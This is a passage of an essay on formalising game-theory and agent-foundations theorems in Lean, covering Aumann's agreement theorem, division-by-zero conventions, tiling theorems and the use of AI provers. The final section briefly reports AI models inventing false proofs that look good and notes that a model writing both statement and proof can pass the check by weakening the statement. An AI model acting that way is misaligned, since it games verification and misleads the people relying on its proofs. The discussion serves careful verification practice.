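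In 2026 the economist Scott Kominers and a group from the AI company Axiom Math formalised the theorem in Lean. The title of their paper calls part of the work "assumption accounting". Axiom Math's accompanying set of files, *Agree to Disagree*, contains the input and output of the company's AxiomProver, and a final version that people cleaned up by hand.

According to Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), the system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. Kominers asked colleagues, who found the assumption reasonable and presumed Aumann knew it. "Broken" is too strong for a proof whose theorem Lean now accepts. Carina Hong, who runs Axiom, told Fortune that Lean users have a saying that if nobody can formalise a proof, it is wrong. But a written proof can also leave out a true step that its readers would supply, and Lean will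 reject it until someone fills in the step.

In comments under his *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted that the exercise had taught anyone much, since researchers have known for half a century that the theorem needs the two people to start with the same probabilities. A reader, Michael Frank Martin, replied that the Lean version shows those probabilities need to agree only about E given C.

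This is correct, but the proof above shows that the theorem then adds little to its premise. The first person's original probability for E given C is q₁ and the second's is q₂, so assuming that these are equal assumes the conclusion. A common starting point is a much stronger premise, but it gives a reason for the equality. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) uses a premise between the two, which is roughly that whenever the two people have the same information, they must give the same probabilities to everything.

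Aumann's paper also assumes that no combination of what the two people might learn has probability zero. In Yang and Brandenburger's example of what can happen otherwise, there are four possible states, a, b, c and d, and Alice and Bob are both initially certain of d. Alice then learns whether the state is one of b and c, and Bob learns whether it is one of a, b and c. If the state is b, both have learned something to which they had given probability zero, so their original probabilities do not determine what they should now believe. Alice may become certain of b and Bob certain of c. They disagree completely about whether the state is b, and each is certain of the disagreement, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on.

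This example can disappear in a formal version of the theorem, because Lean's mathematical library sets x/0 to 0. The usual formula for the probability of E given C divides the probability of both by the probability of C, so it is meaningless when C has probability zero. In Lean, the same formula gives 0, so Alice and Bob both give b a probability of 0 and therefore agree. (Alice also gives "not b" a probability of 0.) The theorem now holds without any premise about positive probabilities, because q₁ and q₂ are both 0 whenever C has probability zero. Lean would rightly accept this apparently stronger theorem, but the extra cases it covers come only from a convention about division.

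### How much of an argument Lean has checked

Papers about self-improvement often combine Lean proofs with prose proofs, as Moser and colleagues do. A reader needs a list of which proofs are in Lean to know what "verified in Lean" covers.

Lu's paper on relative computability studies an agent that learns a rule from a teacher and wants to know when it can do without the teacher. Suppose the agent has a list of N programs, one of which computes the rule. It also has a set of test inputs such that any two listed programs that agree on all the tests agree on every input. Whenever the remaining programs disagree on a test, the agent asks the teacher for the answer and discards the programs that got it wrong. After at most N − 1 questions, all the remaining programs give the same answers on every input, so the agent can keep any one of them.

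Lean has checked that this procedure stops, asks no more than N − 1 questions, never discards the right program, and ends with a program that is right on every input. But the procedure takes the set of tests as given, and Lu also proves that no program can produce such a set for every list of candidates, even if the lists have only two candidates each. Lean has checked one step of this second result, a reduction involving finite lists. The Lean files don't include a classical theorem about the halting problem or the proof of what extra information would be enough. So if A learned B's rule in this way, Lean's guarantee would apply only once somebody had supplied the tests and justified them.

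Duclaux and colleagues also report the cases they could not settle. Their later paper covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, and they determined the outcome for 69 of them. For the other nine, Lean has checked theorems that state what happens if certain short proofs exist and what happens if they do not.

One of the nine pairs is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless its opponent is CupodBot itself. CupodTrollBot will cooperate with DupocBot, but DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove this within k symbols. Such a proof has to show that CupodTrollBot's own search for a proof fails, and nobody knows whether it is short enough. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their tables that it isn't, mark the entries that depend on this assumption, and repeat the analysis with the opposite one.

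### What Lean would demand of the tiling theorems

There seems to be no published Lean version of the 2025 theorems by Demski and colleagues, so the following analysis of what such a version would need is new.

Theorem 1, that under Policy Fairness no self-modifying policy is strictly better than all others, relies on effective policies. Once a Lean file assumes that every policy has one, very little is left to prove:

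```
theorem no_gain {Policy : Type}
    (eff : Policy → Policy) (U : Policy → ℝ)
    (twice : ∀ p, eff (eff p) = eff p)
    (fair : ∀ p q, eff p = eff q → U p = U q)
    (p : Policy) : U (eff p) = U p :=
  fair (eff p) p (twice p)
```

The function eff maps each policy to its effective policy, and U maps each policy to its expected utility. Under the premise "twice", every effective policy is its own effective policy. The premise "fair" is Policy Fairness. The last line contains the whole proof.

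This theorem does not mention self-modification. It holds for any function eff that gives the same result whether applied once or twice. For example, eff could leave every policy unchanged, and the theorem would then show only that each policy is as good as itself. To express what Demski and colleagues meant, a file would have to define which actions modify a policy and what they install, construct eff from these definitions, and prove that the result contains no self-modification.

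Demski and colleagues assume that the construction always succeeds. It should succeed for an agent that remembers everything and acts only a fixed number of times, if each modification affects only responses to later observations that include a memory of it. One could then replace the modifying actions in chronological order. Proving this in Lean would take far more work than the one-line proof above, but we would learn much more about self-modifying agents from it.

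Theorem 3 gives conditions under which A has no reason to force its own later response. If V and all five assumptions are taken as given, its proof is also only a few lines long. Most of the work is in defining V, and formalizing it in Lean would require answering three questions that the written proof can leave aside.

The first concerns actions that A will never take. V(a) is the utility A expects if it takes action a. If A is certain that it will not destroy the beacon, that action has probability zero, and its value is 0 because Lean defines division by zero as 0. Suppose A counts losses, so lighting the lamp is worth −4 and leaving it dark is worth −6. Destroying the beacon then has the highest value because A would never do it. The theorem would still be valid, but the "ordinary action at least as good as self-modification" that it guarantees could be destroying the beacon.

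A file could avoid this by requiring A to give every action a positive probability, but then A could never be certain that it will spare the beacon. The file could instead give A a separate set of probabilities for each condition, as Yang and Brandenburger do, with rules for how these sets relate to one another. Someone would then have to justify the probabilities for actions A never takes, because A's original probabilities do not determine them, as Alice and Bob's disagreement shows.

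The second question is how to handle ties. The theorem refers to J, the later response in the best pair of responses, and assumes A is certain that J is the same as K, the later response that looks best when considered separately. Suppose A presses a green or red button now and another this evening. Two presses of the same colour are worth 10, and a mixed pair is worth nothing, so there are two best pairs. If Lean breaks the tie in favour of green, J is green. But if A gives itself a 51 per cent chance of pressing red now, red looks slightly better for the evening, at 5.1 against 4.9, so K is red. The assumption fails, although A could safely press red now and leave the evening's choice to its later self. A more faithful version might require only that K belong to some best pair, but the assumption that A trusts its later choice would then need to be restated to match.

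The third question is how A can be uncertain about its own expectations. A is meant to be unsure which response K is. In Lean's library, as in ordinary probability theory, an expected value is a single number, the same in every possible world. If the definition of K uses A's probabilities in the usual way, K is one fixed action, and A is certain which one. J is fixed too, so A's faith in J is trivial, as it was for the all-knowing reasoner in the previous section. Lean would accept the theorem, but it would be about an agent that already knows what it will do in the evening.

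A formaliser could keep A's uncertainty by giving each possible world its own version of A's probabilities, so that K differs between worlds. The file would then need a premise connecting these probabilities to the ones A uses now. Dorst and colleagues study the conditions under which one defers to an expert, and those conditions could serve as a model for this premise. Logical inductors are another possibility, since they can be unsure of their own later prices. In either case, the most useful test would be an example of an agent that satisfies all five assumptions and gives at least two evening responses a real chance of being K.

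### When AI writes the proofs

Demski has complained that AI models are of little use for this kind of research because they invent false proofs, favoring answers that look good over correct ones. This is much less of a problem when the proof has to be in Lean, because the model can try again whenever the kernel rejects its proof.

AI provers have also become good enough to do most of this work. Models based on Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the Lean code for Duclaux and colleagues, including about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, in about two months. Axiom's prover has 264 solutions on Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems. AI writes all of *Tau Ceti*, a growing library of formal mathematics from Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, while people direct and review the plans. Kumar and Fallenstein's 2017 estimate that their Botworld robot needed four more person-years of work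 may therefore be far too high for the missing proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, statements and structure themselves. This makes sense, because a model that writes both the statement and the proof can pass the kernel's check by making the statement easier. The comparator tool described in the first section can check that the model has proved the statement people wrote beforehand. People still have to decide, for instance, how A should value an action it will never take.

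When proofs take little effort to produce, it is easier to test a statement before relying on it. People can ask a prover to derive 0 = 1 from the premises, to find an example that satisfies them, or to derive the conclusion from one suspicious premise alone. They can also remove a premise that should matter and check whether the theorem still holds. For Aumann's theorem, this would show that the premise about positive probabilities had become unnecessary, and lead someone to check how the file defines division. But a statement could pass all these tests even if, under its definitions, an action counts as safe because the beacon will stand for one more step.
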